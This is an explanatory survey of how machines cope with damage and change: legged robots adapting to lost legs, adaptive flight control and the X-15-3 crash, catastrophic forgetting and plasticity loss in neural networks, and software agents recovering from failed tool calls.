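Much of the research on recovery from damage uses robots with four or six legs. After losing a leg, such a robot can revise a model of its own body, search a stored set of movements, or rely on a control program trained on many simulated faults.

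### Revising a model of the body

In 2006, Josh Bongard and colleagues presented a robot that inferred a model of its own structure by comparing its motor commands with its sensor readings. After losing a part, the robot revised the model and used it to find a new way to move.

Farghdani and Chhabra (2025), in *Evolutionary Gait Reconfiguration in Damaged Legged Robots*, also plan with a body model, but they do not diagnose the damage. They give their program for a six-legged robot a correct list of the broken legs and assume that these have come off or can move out of the way.

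The program first chooses the order in which the legs step. An undamaged robot swings three legs forward while the other three hold it up. If one leg breaks, this pattern would leave only two legs supporting the robot for half of each cycle, so the program swings at most two of the remaining five at once. With two legs missing, it swings only one at a time. This keeps at least three feet on the ground at all times.

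This stability makes the robot slower, because each foot has to stay down while the others step in turn. If step length and the time needed to swing a leg stay the same, the robot walks at half its normal speed with five legs and at a third with four. With three legs, it can't lift any of them without losing its support, so the gradual decline in speed ends in a complete stop. The method also needs at least two working legs on each side, so it fails after only two legs break if both are on the same side.

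The program then adjusts 14 numbers that set each foot's position and the length and height of the steps. It simulates many candidates, combines good ones and repeats, rewarding distance and penalising drift, turning and rocking. Farghdani and Chhabra report that this restored walking in under an hour in experiments with a real robot. The search puts no strain on the damaged robot because every attempt is simulated, but only a machine that can stand still can wait an hour for the result.

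### Searching a stored set of movements

In 2015, Antoine Cully and colleagues published a method called Intelligent Trial and Error. Before any damage occurs, a computer simulates many ways of walking and stores how well each one works. A damaged robot doesn't have to identify what broke. It tries a promising gait, measures the result, and updates the predicted performance of similar gaits.

*Persistent Profile-Guided Reset-Free Recovery Improves Final Gait Selection after Irreversible Leg Damage* (Kim, 2026) builds a version of this search to compare with a newer method. This version describes each gait by seven numbers, including stride length and how evenly the gait uses the left and right legs. A single short trial can rule out a whole family of similar gaits, because a poor score also lowers the predictions for gaits close to the one tested. For example, if a gait scores 0.30 less than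 expected, the update formula lowers the prediction by about 0.16 for a gait at a distance of 0.5, but by only 0.003 for one at a distance of 1.5.

Kim compared a new method with the older style of search on 108 simulated tasks in which a six-legged robot lost a leg, lost the lower part of a leg, or had a leg's joints lock. Nobody put the robot back on its feet between trials. The new method predicts how each gait will perform over a longer period, favors gaits with less uncertain predictions, and stops early if the trials go badly. On a scale from 0 to 1, its final gait scored on average 0.106 higher than the older search's final gait and 0.086 higher than the robot's default gait.

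Those two differences imply that the older style of search ended about 0.02 below the robot that never adapted. It also failed almost totally about ten percentage points more often. Searching can therefore be worse than not adapting, although Kim's version chose among only 24 gaits and is not a copy of the 2015 method.

Kim also scored the whole recovery, including the trials:

| Damage | Score without adaptation | Change with Kim's method | Average number of trials |
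|---|---|---|---|
| Leg lost | 0.097 | +0.035 | 1.9 |
| Lower leg lost | 0.099 | +0.027 | 1.7 |
| Joints locked | 0.418 | −0.035 | 4.0 |

None of these changes is statistically clear, but the last row makes sense. With locked joints, the default gait still worked fairly well, so trying worse gaits lowered performance during the search, even though the final gait was 0.098 better. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how long the robot will keep walking. If a search wastes the equivalent of 10 seconds of walking and finds a gait that is 20% faster, the robot makes up the loss after another 50 seconds.

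When the robot had lost all or part of a leg, Kim's method stopped after the first trial in 50 of 72 tasks. Much of its advantage in these cases may come from a better first guess. Scores after this damage also remained low in absolute terms.

### Practising with faults in advance

A robot can react much faster if it has already learned what to do. Gravina, Rossini and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Fault-Tolerant Locomotion with Adaptive Gait Timing*, trained a control network for Kyon, a 68 kg four-legged robot. In simulation, 8,192 copies of the robot walked over stepped pyramids, and the training program rewarded them for following speed commands. During each run, a random joint lost most of its strength at a random moment. At first the joint kept a quarter of its strength, and the program reduced this towards zero as the network improved.

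During training, a second network scores the control network's actions using a correct list of the working and broken joints. The control network doesn't get this list, but training pushes its internal summary of recent sensor readings towards the summary that the second network forms with full information. The finished robot runs without the second network, so the control network has to infer the damage from its sensor readings. For example, a joint that doesn't move towards the commanded angle may have lost power.

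With two successive readings, a fiftieth of a second apart, instead of one, the network got most of the benefit of a longer memory. Gravina and colleagues conclude that changes over a single step contain enough information to infer the robot's hidden state. But this result doesn't isolate how well the network recognises faults. The network receives joint angles but not speeds, and it can calculate the speeds from two successive angles, which helps a healthy robot walk too.

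In simulation, this network came closer than two simpler versions to matching a network that received the exact location of the failed joint. Knee faults were generally the hardest to handle. The robot often walked on three legs after a knee fault, whereas a leg with a faulty hip could still help support it. The physical Kyon robot kept walking on flat ground after its rear left knee lost power. The researchers did not test it on uneven ground because it had no system for sensing the terrain.

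Turrisi, Pali and colleagues (2026), in *Mixture-of-Experts RL for Fault-Tolerant Legged Locomotion*, use separate networks for diagnosis and control on a Unitree Go2, a commercial four-legged robot. One network identifies the fault from recent sensor readings and activates the control network for that fault. In simulation, these specialists performed about as well as a single general network when nothing was broken, and better when one leg was disabled. Their advantage was largest with both hind legs disabled, when the robot has to drag its body. This may be because dragging has little in common with trotting, and a general network must store both skills in the same weights.

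The real Go2 crossed rocks with one hind leg disabled and pulled itself over flat ground with both hind legs disabled. These were demonstrations, without a measured comparison on hardware. A wrong diagnosis would activate the wrong specialist. The number of specialists could also grow quickly, since a robot with 12 joints has 12 possible single-joint faults but 66 possible pairs. Each specialist learns only from simulated robots with its own fault, so covering more faults takes more simulation.

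No control network can help if the robot loses its only battery or computer. *Reconfigurable legged metamachines that run on autonomous modular legs* (Yu, Matthews and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with robots built from jointed modules, each with its own motor, battery, sensors and processor. Yu and colleagues trained one network to imitate several controllers specialised for different amputations. It kept a five-module robot moving after losses that were absent from training, and it did not slow the undamaged robot. The robots still depended on a single remote computer, which ran the network over Wi-Fi, but Yu and colleagues say the walking program could in principle run on a module's own chip.

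### Adaptive control in one equation

Aircraft usually have to respond to damage without stopping to search. One way to do this is adaptive control, in which a controller keeps adjusting its own settings while it runs. A very simple model shows how this works:

x(t + 1) = x(t) + b · u(t)

Here x is a deviation (such as how far an aircraft's nose is from the intended angle), u is the command, and b is how strongly the command acts. Suppose the controller uses the rule u(t) = −k · x(t), where the gain k is how hard it responds to a deviation. Then x(t + 1) = (1 − bk) · x(t).

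If b and k are both 1, the controller removes any deviation in one step. If a fault halves b to 0.5, a deviation of 8 shrinks to 4, then 2, then 1, so even a controller that never adapts degrades gracefully here. An adaptive controller can restore one-step correction. After commanding −8 and measuring a change of −4, it estimates b as −4/−8 = 0.5 and sets k to 2, which makes bk equal to 1 again.

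But a real rudder can only move so far. Suppose u can't exceed 1 in either direction, and wind adds 0.6 to the deviation at every step. With b = 1, the controller has enough force to cancel the wind. With b = 0.5, its strongest command removes only 0.5 per step, so the deviation grows by at least 0.1 per step whatever the controller does. Adaptation can hide much of the damage while b is above 0.6, but it can't stop the deviation from growing once b falls below that.

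The limit can also make the controller's estimate of b wrong. Suppose b is 0.5, k is 2, the deviation is 1 and there is no wind. The controller commands −2, but the rudder applies only −1, so the deviation falls to 0.5. If the controller calculates b from the command instead of what the rudder applied, it gets −0.5/−2 = 0.25 and raises k to 4. Now bk is 2, and a small deviation of 0.2 alternates between 0.2 and −0.2.

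Larger deviations cause larger errors. Starting from a deviation of 3 with the correct gain of 2, the controller commands −6, measures a change of only −0.5, and raises its gain to 12. Its next command, −30, again produces a change of only −0.5, so it raises the gain to 60. With that gain, a deviation of just 0.01 becomes −0.29 one step later. If the controller doesn't correct the gain quickly, the system then enters a limit cycle, a self-sustaining oscillation between 0.21 and −0.29 that uses the system's full force at every step.

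The remedy is to estimate b from the command the rudder actually applied. *Adaptive Flight Control in the Presence of Limits on Magnitude and Rate* (2019) goes further and builds limits on the size and speed of control movements into the adaptation rule. The method gave good results in three flight simulations.

### The Rohrs counterexample

Control theorists had proved by about 1980 that several adaptive controllers are stable, meaning that deviations do not grow without limit. The proofs assumed that a simple model described the controlled system correctly. Charles Rohrs and colleagues then broke this assumption in simulation by adding to the system a small, fast, well-damped response of the kind that engineers normally leave out of their models. The controllers became unstable when the target oscillated rapidly, or even when a modest oscillation disturbed the measurements.

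The cause was delay. Every physical system takes some time to respond, which hardly matters while things change slowly. But in a fast enough oscillation, the response arrives half a cycle late, so a push meant to reduce the deviation increases it. Because the error persists, the adaptation rule raises the gain, which makes the problem worse. The gain can rise slowly for a long time, while the system appears to work normally, before it exceeds the limit of stability.

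The simple model behaves similarly if the controller's readings are one step old:

x(t + 1) = x(t) − bk · x(t − 1)

Suppose that b is 1 and the controller has estimated it perfectly, so it sets the gain k to 1. Starting from two deviations of 1, the sequence is 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0, 1, 1, repeating forever. The gain that was ideal without a delay never removes the deviation, whereas a gain of 0.25 would make it die out. A better estimate of b doesn't help, because the mistake is that the controller's model leaves out the delay.

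Designers can reduce this risk by capping the gain, or by pausing adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise. Both measures also make the controller less able to respond to real damage.

### The X-15-3 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that a B-52 bomber carried to 45,000 feet and released. It could climb above 350,000 feet, where there is almost no air for its tail surfaces to push against, and then return to dense air at several times the speed of sound. In the simple model, this means b varied enormously during every flight.

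On two of the three X-15s, the pilot could select the gains. The third, the X-15-3, had Honeywell's MH-96 adaptive controller. According to NASA's *Experience with the X-15 Adaptive Flight Control System* (1971), the MH-96 raised the gain until the controls began to oscillate slightly at the edge of instability, then adjusted the gain to keep that oscillation small, all without calculating b.

This worked well for years. Pilots preferred the MH-96 for flights out of the atmosphere and generally didn't notice when an electronic component failed. Engineers fitted a distorted tail panel without affecting how the aircraft handled. But the MH-96 also corrected for changes that pilots used as cues, such as the shift in balance when the landing gear comes down, and they were less comfortable about losing these.

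The method had two weaknesses in how it measured the oscillation. Electrical noise could look like oscillation, which made the MH-96 lower the gain when the aircraft needed more control. Large commands could overload the electronics and hide the oscillation, which made the MH-96 raise the gain too far. The same tail surfaces controlled both pitch (nose up or down) and roll, so if pitch used up all their movement, none was left for roll. Pilots briefly lost control of roll this way on two flights.

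*The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, reconstructs the 65th flight of the X-15-3, which Major Michael Adams flew on 15 November 1967 with a full schedule of experiments. One minute after launch, at about 90,000 feet, the motor of an experimental probe in the right wingtip began to arc, causing electrical interference that lasted almost three minutes. Managers had not required an environmental test of the probe because they did not consider it critical to flight.

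The problem affected the pilot's information and controls at the same time. Warning lights came on for the inertial computer, which supplied altitude, speed and attitude data, and the pilot, Adams, had no reliable backup at high altitude. The small rocket jets that steer the aircraft in thin air worked only intermittently. The MH-96 normally switched them on when its gain was high, so a lower gain could disable them. Adams also reported losing the dampers that suppress unwanted pitch and roll.

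While Adams rocked the wings for an experiment, the aircraft banked too far and began to drift slowly to the right. He had switched his main attitude instrument to a rarely used mode, in which the same display meant something different. When he later took direct control of the jets with a separate stick, he seems to have read the instrument as if it were in normal mode. He also left the MH-96 on, although he was supposed to disengage it.

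Ground control also had signs of trouble, including erratic data and Adams's own reports, but kept reassuring him. At 10:33:25, the flight controller told him he was in "real good shape". When Adams reported a spin 36 seconds later, the controller replied, "Let's get your experiment in and the camera on."

At 10:34:30, the aircraft came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down and in a steep dive. Adams had a good chance of rolling upright and landing, according to NASA's online account. But seven seconds later, the MH-96 entered a limit cycle that drove the tail surfaces back and forth to their limits at 26 degrees per second, their maximum speed.

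The aircraft was falling into denser air, so the gain needed to drop quickly. Air at 65,000 feet is about twelve times as dense as at 118,000 feet. In the simple model, a gain of 4 is right when b is 0.25, but if b rises to 1, every deviation triples and changes sign at each step. According to the online account, the oscillation kept the MH-96 from lowering the gain as needed. Near 65,000 feet, the forces on the aircraft exceeded 15 times the force of gravity. It broke up 17 seconds after the oscillation began, and Adams died.

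### How far adaptation was to blame

*Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, a 2008 conference paper by Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, describes the controller as central to the accident. They simulated the X-15 with a reconstruction of its MH-96 controller and modelled the electrical disturbance as an 80% loss of effectiveness in the right tail surface. The simulated aircraft drifted off its heading, left its flight path near the peak, went into a spin and developed a limit cycle.

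Dydek and colleagues then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller, which completed the flight with the same fault. The new controller builds on a conventional one and limits how far its adjustable settings can grow. It also calculates how much of the error comes from the control surfaces reaching their limits and ignores that part when it adapts, which prevents the mistake in the rudder example. They conclude that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with such controllers.

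The redesigned controller handled a weak tail surface in simulation, but that doesn't show it would have handled the actual flight. The 80% loss was an assumption, and the simulation did not reproduce the excessive wing rocking or the recovery from the spin. It also left out interference in the sensor readings and a pilot who could misread an instrument. As the Rohrs counterexample shows, a proof of stability covers only what the model includes.

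Dydek and colleagues relied mainly on the radio transcript for the sequence of events. Later investigators used reconstructed flight data and attributed the accident to more causes. Orr, Statler and Barshi (2014), in *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, found that failures in the electrical, control and instrument systems also influenced the pilot's decisions. Barshi and colleagues judge that the flight could very likely have been recovered if ground control had aborted it when the malfunctions became clear.

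They nevertheless attribute the breakup itself to the MH-96, since its oscillation produced the loads that destroyed the aircraft. Disengaging it would probably have prevented the oscillation. The best-supported reading seems to be that adaptation did not start the emergency but removed a real chance of surviving it. Its role in the loss of control before the spin is harder to separate from the effects of the failing instruments and the pilot's workload.

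The accident is also weak evidence about adaptive control in general. *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) reports that it was the only aerospace flight accident by then in which a crew member died on a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system. But few crewed vehicles had used one, so little can be inferred about the risk per flight from the absence of other deaths.

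### Conditions for safe adaptation

A damaged machine needs enough remaining force, because adjusting the gain cannot create more. In the rudder example, b multiplied by the largest possible command must be at least as large as the disturbance. An adaptive controller can hide how close it is to this limit, but the size of its commands shows it. With wind of 0.6 per step, holding the deviation steady takes 60% of the available command when b is 1 and 86% when b is 0.7. Pilots and engineers therefore need to see how much control is left as well as how well the aircraft is flying.

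The fault also has to be visible in the data. While the deviation is zero, the controller gives no command and learns nothing about b, so a damaged rudder can go unnoticed until the aircraft needs it. Small commands reveal little because gusts can hide their effect. If b is 0.5 and the controller commands −0.2, the deviation should change by −0.1, but a gust of 0.1 cancels this and makes the rudder look dead. With a command of −1, the same gust leaves a change of −0.4, so the estimate is 0.4, much closer to the true value. Even large commands can't distinguish a dead rudder from a stuck sensor, since the readings don't respond to commands in either case. The controller needs a second source of information to tell them apart.

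How much time there is depends on how fast deviations grow without control. Suppose each deviation grows by 20% per step if nothing opposes it:

x(t + 1) = 1.2 · x(t) + b · u(t)

With b = 0.5 and commands no larger than 1, the controller can remove at most 0.5 per step. The deviation grows by 0.2x per step, so the controller can shrink it only if x is below 2.5. If the deviation starts at 1 and the controller spends five steps on diagnosis without acting, it reaches 2.49 and recovery is just possible. After six steps it is 2.99, which is too large to correct even with a perfect diagnosis. With an undamaged rudder, the limit would be 5 and the controller would have eight steps, so the fault that makes diagnosis necessary also shortens the time available for it.

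Trials use up the same margin. Suppose the controller tests a command of 1 that turns out to push the wrong way. A deviation of 1 becomes 1.7, which the controller can still correct, but a deviation of 2 becomes 2.9, and recovery is no longer possible. A trial is therefore safe only if the machine can recover from the worst plausible result, which depends on both the trial and the machine's state. When no trial meets this condition, the machine needs a backup controller that already works or, if it can stop, a safe way to do so.

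## How learning a new task can destroy an old one

A network can lose a skill even when none of its parts has failed. It stores many skills in the same weights, so a change that improves one skill can ruin another. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when training on something new quickly wipes out most of an old skill. The loss goes unnoticed unless someone keeps testing the old skill, because the score on the new task keeps rising.

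### Forgetting with two weights

A single unit with two weights can show how this happens. Suppose it should output 1 for the input a = (1, 0) and −1 for the input b = (0.8, 0.6). It first learns only a, which gives it the weights (1, 0). It then outputs 1 for a and 0.8 × 1 + 0.6 × 0 = 0.8 for b.

Training then continues on b alone. Gradient descent changes each weight in proportion to the input it multiplies, so the weights move parallel to b until the answer to b is −1. They stop at (−0.44, −1.08), where the answer to a is −0.44 instead of 1.

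For inputs of length 1, like these, the damage follows a simple rule:

change in the answer to a = overlap × change in the answer to b

The overlap is the sum of the products of matching inputs, here 1 × 0.8 + 0 × 0.6 = 0.8. The answer to b has to change by −1.8, so the answer to a changes by 0.8 × −1.8 = −1.44. If b were (0, 1), the overlap would be zero. Training would end with the weights at (1, −1), and the answer to a would not change.

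Overlap can also help. If the correct answer to b were 0.8, the unit would get it right without any training on b, which is a simple case of generalisation. If the correct answer were 1, training on b would move the answer to a only from 1 to 1.16. Severe forgetting therefore requires both overlap and conflicting answers.

The unit also has enough capacity for both tasks, since it answers both correctly with the weights (1, −3). Training on b alone misses this solution because errors on a no longer change the weights.

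### The first experiments

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review, describes an early demonstration that Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen published in 1989. Their network first learned 17 sums that involve adding one, such as 4 + 1, and then started on 17 sums that involve adding two. Within five rounds of training on the new sums, accuracy on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by the fifteenth round it was 0%.

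People forget more gradually. In a 1959 experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first pairs faded little by little.

A network that gives wrong answers on an old task may still have some of the knowledge it learned. Some networks that seemed to have forgotten everything relearned it very quickly, although later work found that others did not. French's review also describes rats that first learned to expect food after 40 seconds, then learned to expect it after 8 seconds. They relearned the 40-second interval no faster than they had learned the 8-second one, as if they remembered nothing from the first training. Rats that had learned both intervals together could later switch quickly between them.

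### French's argument

French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*, attributed forgetting to overlap between the representations of different items. A look-up table stores items separately, so adding one doesn't harm the others, but it can't generalise to items it hasn't stored. A distributed network can generalise because different items share units and weights, but this sharing also means that learning new items can damage old ones. French concluded that "you can't have it both ways". The 1999 review adds that the shared weights that cause forgetting also help a network degrade gracefully when it is damaged.

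French tested this on a network with eight middle units, which learned eleven pairs of patterns and then one more. Learning the extra pair ruined the network's answer to an old pair, which took an average of 330 training cycles to relearn. French then reduced the overlap by "sharpening", which makes the most active units slightly more active and the others less active. Relearning took 81 cycles with one sharpened unit per pattern and 53 with two, but 326 with four, almost as long as without sharpening. Two may have worked best because two active units out of eight allow 28 distinct patterns, while one allows only eight, too few for eleven pairs.

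French expected sharpening to reduce the network's ability to generalise. Sharpening should also make the network more fragile, because a pattern that depends on two units loses about half its signal when one of them fails.

Overlap puts old knowledge at risk, but it doesn't fully explain why the loss is so sudden. The associative memory described earlier also shares its weights between patterns, but it makes only one small, fixed change for each pattern. Ordinary training, by contrast, keeps changing the weights until the new answers are right, even if the old ones become wrong. French's review lists several distributed memories that forget gradually, at least until they reach a storage limit and retrieval abruptly fails.

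### Losing the ability to learn

Besides forgetting old tasks, a network can lose its plasticity, the ability to learn new ones. One can happen without the other. For example, the two-weight unit forgot a but learned b perfectly.

Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024), in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, measured plasticity separately from forgetting. They used pictures of 1,000 kinds of things to give a network a long sequence of tasks. In each task, the network had to tell two kinds apart, such as cats and houses. The researchers trained it on 1,200 pictures per task, then tested it on 200 others from the same task. They did not test it on earlier tasks, so forgetting could not lower the score.

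The network reached up to 88% accuracy on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, its accuracy was close to or below that of a linear network, a much simpler system with no middle layers. The tasks had not become harder, so the network had become worse at learning.

In a second experiment, the network started with five kinds of pictures and got five more at a time, up to 100, while still training on all the earlier ones. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. So keeping all the old data doesn't guarantee that a network can go on learning well.

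A third experiment trained a simulated ant-like robot to walk. Even when the floor never changed, the robot's performance improved for about 3 million training steps and then collapsed. After 20 million steps, the robot failed every attempt.

Many units in these networks had become inactive. A unit that replaces negative sums with zero will always output zero if its sum is negative for every input. Slightly changing its weights then doesn't change its output, so its gradient is zero and training cannot revive it. In *Spectral Collapse Drives Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Prakash, He and colleagues propose a broader explanation. They found that before a network fails to learn a new task, its error surface loses meaningful curvature, which makes gradient descent ineffective.

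Protecting a network against faults does not necessarily preserve its plasticity. Dropout helped NeuroComp's small network keep working when units were missing, but Dohare and colleagues found that it worsened the loss of plasticity.

Larger models keep their plasticity for longer. Hernandez-Garcia, Figliolia and Millidge (2026), in *Can Scale Save Us From Plasticity Loss in Large Language Models?*, trained language models with 5 million to 314 million weights, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. The models cycled through eight languages, with 5 billion tokens of each at a time. After each cycle, the researchers trained a copy of the model on Vietnamese, measured how quickly it learned, and discarded the copy. Learning improved at first, but it eventually began to get worse in every model. With P weights, the decline began after about this many language blocks:

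T = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ × P^0.83

By this formula, a model with ten times as many weights keeps its plasticity for only about 6.7 times as long. The decline would begin after about 1.8 trillion tokens for a model with 1 billion weights and 9 trillion tokens for one with 7 billion weights. These are long extrapolations from small models, and the effect was so small that differences between the languages often obscured it.

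Three of the smaller models also lost plasticity when they trained on a constant mixture of all eight languages, so the loss doesn't require sudden changes of task. Inactive units can't be the whole cause, because the 12-million-weight model's ability to learn kept falling after the fifth cycle even though its share of inactive units did not rise.

### Large models trained in sequence

How much a large model forgets depends heavily on the training method. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen2.5-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights, to answer science questions, use software tools and answer medical questions, one after another. With ordinary fine-tuning, which trains a model to copy expert answers, the model got worse at each skill as soon as training moved on to the next.

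Their alternative, self-distillation, largely prevented this. The model writes its own answer to a question. A second copy of the model, which also sees an expert's answer, calculates how likely it would have been to choose each token, and training moves the first copy towards those probabilities. The model therefore learns from the expert in something close to its own style. Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning and about four times as long. It also worked poorly in a 3-billion-weight model, which was not good enough at learning from an example in its prompt.

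One likely reason for the difference is how far training moves a model from its original behaviour. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries its own answers and training favours the successful ones. Reinforcement learning preserved old skills much better at the same level of success on the new task. They also measured how far each model's answers to the new task had drifted from the original model's. This drift explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image experiment and 71% in language models.

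In the image experiment, the researchers also chose training labels that solved the new task while changing the model's existing behavior as little as possible. Ordinary training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. So reinforcement learning seems to help because it stays close to what the model already does, and other methods can do the same.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) found a weaker relationship. The correlation between drift and forgetting across its models and tasks was only 0.52, so drift accounted for about 27% of the variation in forgetting. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) still supports the practical advice. After a larger model rewrote the training examples to resemble the smaller model's own answers, training on medical material caused almost no forgetting on 14 tests, averaged over three models.

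### Replay

The most direct protection is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In the two-weight example, alternating between b and a moves the weights towards (1, −3). After ten rounds, the answer to a is 1 and the answer to b is −0.98.

Replaying a small store of old examples during later training can be enough to limit forgetting in a large model. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) trained robot-control models to imitate demonstrations of ten tasks, one after another. In one set of tasks, the success rate of a model called Pi0 on earlier tasks fell by an average of 70 percentage points without replay. With a fifth of the old data, it didn't fall at all. With 2% of the data, large pretrained models lost about 10 to 20 points, compared with 40 to 50 for small networks trained from scratch. With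 0.2%, both kinds of model forgot the earlier tasks almost completely, but a little further training quickly restored some of the large models' lost skill.

Replay needs extra computation and access to old data, which may be private or no longer available. A network can generate a substitute for that data. In 1995, Anthony Robins fed random inputs into a trained network, recorded its outputs, and mixed these pairs into later training. *Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to text. Before the new training begins, a copy of the model writes samples resembling the text it learned from, and training then penalises changes in the model's predictions on those samples. This almost eliminated forgetting when a model with about a billion weights learned Verilog, a language for designing computer chips.

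But replay can't add capacity for new knowledge. Marek and colleagues taught Spanish to two English-trained models with 6 million weights each. One had been trained on 20 tokens per weight and learned Spanish without losing English. The other had been trained on 17,000 tokens per weight and had little spare capacity, so it lost some English with every gain in Spanish. Spare capacity therefore helps a network learn new tasks as well as keep working when units fail. Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 50 million weights and only one new task.

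### Penalties and separate modules

Another method, elastic weight consolidation, penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In the example, only the first weight affects the answer to a. If a strong penalty holds it at 1, training on b can change only the second weight and reaches (1, −3), which solves both tasks. Any further change to the weights would make at least one of the old answers wrong, so preserving them fixes the answer to a third input, (0.6, 0.8), at −1.8, whether or not that is correct.

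In practice, telling which weights matter is hard when a model has billions of them. The penalty barely helped Pi0, which lost 61 points with it and 70 without it.

Separate modules avoid the conflict by giving each task its own weights. The old weights stay fixed, so the system can still do the old task as long as it picks the right module. However, each task needs extra storage, and a new module learns nothing from the others unless the designer connects them. *MSSR* (2026), which studies replay for language models, describes separate modules as harder to deploy and replay as more practical.

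Hu, Shim and colleagues (2026), in *Simple Recipe Works*, compared these methods on a robot-control model that learned tasks in sequence by reinforcement learning. The model adjusted only a small set of added weights. The results for one group of tasks were:

| Method | Final success rate | Points lost on earlier tasks | Change on untrained tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 81.2% | 0.3 | +5.6 points |
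| Penalty on important weights | 66.1% | 0.7 | +1.1 points |
| Replay | 80.2% | 0.6 | −2.3 points |
| Separate modules | 79.6% | 0.0 | 0.0 points |

Training without protection caused almost no forgetting, so the other methods had little to prevent and mostly added drawbacks. The penalty did the most harm because it hampered new learning. Hu and colleagues attribute the result to the combination of a large pretrained model, reinforcement learning and the small set of adjustable weights. Removing any one of these increased forgetting considerably. The model also already succeeded about 57% of the time before this training. A robot that has to learn entirely new movements may need to change more, and so forget more.

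### Resetting little-used units

These methods protect old skills. To preserve plasticity instead, Dohare and colleagues used continual backpropagation, which occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. It scores each unit by the size of its output multiplied by the total size of its outgoing weights, averaged over recent examples. It then gives the lowest-scoring unit new random incoming weights and sets its outgoing weights to zero, so the unit at first has no effect on the rest of the network. The unit can't be replaced again during a grace period, which gives it time to become useful.

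Replacements are rare. In the experiment with 100 kinds of pictures, the method replaced about one unit every 200 training steps in a layer of 512. It eliminated the loss of plasticity in that experiment and also kept a network learning through thousands of two-picture tasks. A simpler method, which keeps pulling all weights towards zero, often helped too. In the walking robot, however, it made the weights so small that the robot couldn't settle on a good way of walking.

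Resetting units doesn't protect old tasks and might speed up forgetting. The score mostly reflects the last hundred or so examples, so a unit that matters only for a task the network hasn't practised lately can look useless and be reset. A system that must keep its old skills while learning new ones may need both resets and replay.

### When forgetting leaves later learning unharmed

Failure on an earlier task doesn't harm later learning if the later task doesn't need the lost skill and the network can still change. A network that can no longer tell cats from houses can still learn to tell stop signs from school buses. Forgetting can even help when a model has little capacity left, as when the nearly full language model learned Spanish by losing English.

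If a later task depends on the old one, forgetting the old task causes errors in the later one too. Suppose a second unit takes the first unit's answer to a and learns to multiply it by 10. The second unit should output 10, but after the first unit has trained on b, it outputs −4.4. It still multiplies correctly, but its input from the first unit is now wrong. Similarly, a model that has forgotten addition will struggle to learn long multiplication.

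A network that scores well on every old task may still struggle to learn a new one, so developers need to test that ability separately. They can train a temporary copy on an unfamiliar task, as Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues did with Vietnamese, and compare how quickly it and an earlier version learn. If the copy learns more slowly, restoring the forgotten skills won't necessarily fix the problem.

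## How software agents recover after a failed step

A network that has forgotten a skill makes mistakes in later tasks that need it. An agent's later steps can likewise depend on the results of earlier ones, but the agent can often replace a missing result while the job is still running.

### Which steps a failure blocks

Suppose an agent arranges a business trip. It looks up the meeting's address, searches for nearby hotels, books one, checks the weather forecast, and emails the traveller a summary. We can draw this job as a graph, with an arrow from each step to every step that uses its result. Arrows lead from the address lookup to the hotel search, from the search to the booking, and from the booking and the forecast check to the email.

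Suppose an agent has to look up a meeting's address, check the weather forecast, search for a hotel and write an email. If the address lookup fails, the agent can still check the forecast, which doesn't depend on the address. The hotel search does need the address, but the agent may get it by repeating the lookup or find it in the meeting invitation. If the forecast fails, the agent can leave it out, because the email is still useful without it. So a later step can succeed after an earlier failure if it can do without the missing result, or if the agent can obtain that result again or replace it.

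In *Prefix Executability*, Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents finish a job after a failed step. They used 200 multi-step tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark of tool use, and recorded the first invalid call in each run, that is, the first call the tools could not carry out. One agent, built on Llama 4 Maverick, wrote a plan and followed it without checking it first. Of its 200 runs, 190 contained an invalid call, and 138 of those still succeeded.

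These failures were often easy to repair. An agent that tries to delete a contact without the contact's ID number, for example, gets an error, looks up the number and tries again. But recovery also depended on how the agent worked. With GPT-5.4 as the model, the results were:

| Agent | Runs with an invalid call | Recovered in those runs | Overall success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each step as it goes | 61 of 200 | 0% | 61% |
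| Follows an unchecked plan | 106 of 200 | 88% | 94% |
| Follows a checked plan | 12 of 200 | 0% | 94% |

The two planning agents succeeded equally often, but the one with the unchecked plan made invalid calls in more than half of its runs. That difference matters if an invalid call costs money or a person has to fix it. Checking the plan showed no clear benefit on customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop, perhaps because a customer's replies can make a plan outdated.

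### The arithmetic of recovery

Let p be the chance that a step succeeds at the first attempt, d the chance that the agent detects a failure, and r the chance that it repairs a failure it has detected. The step can succeed at once, or it can fail and then go through both detection and repair, so its overall chance of success is:

q = p + (1 − p)dr

If a job has n steps and needs all of them, the chance of completing it is qⁿ. For 50 steps with p = 0.98:

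| Recovery | Jobs completed | Jobs with at least one undetected failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36% | – |
| d = 0.9, r = 0.8 | 76% | 10% |
| d = 0.5, r = 0.8 | 55% | 39% |

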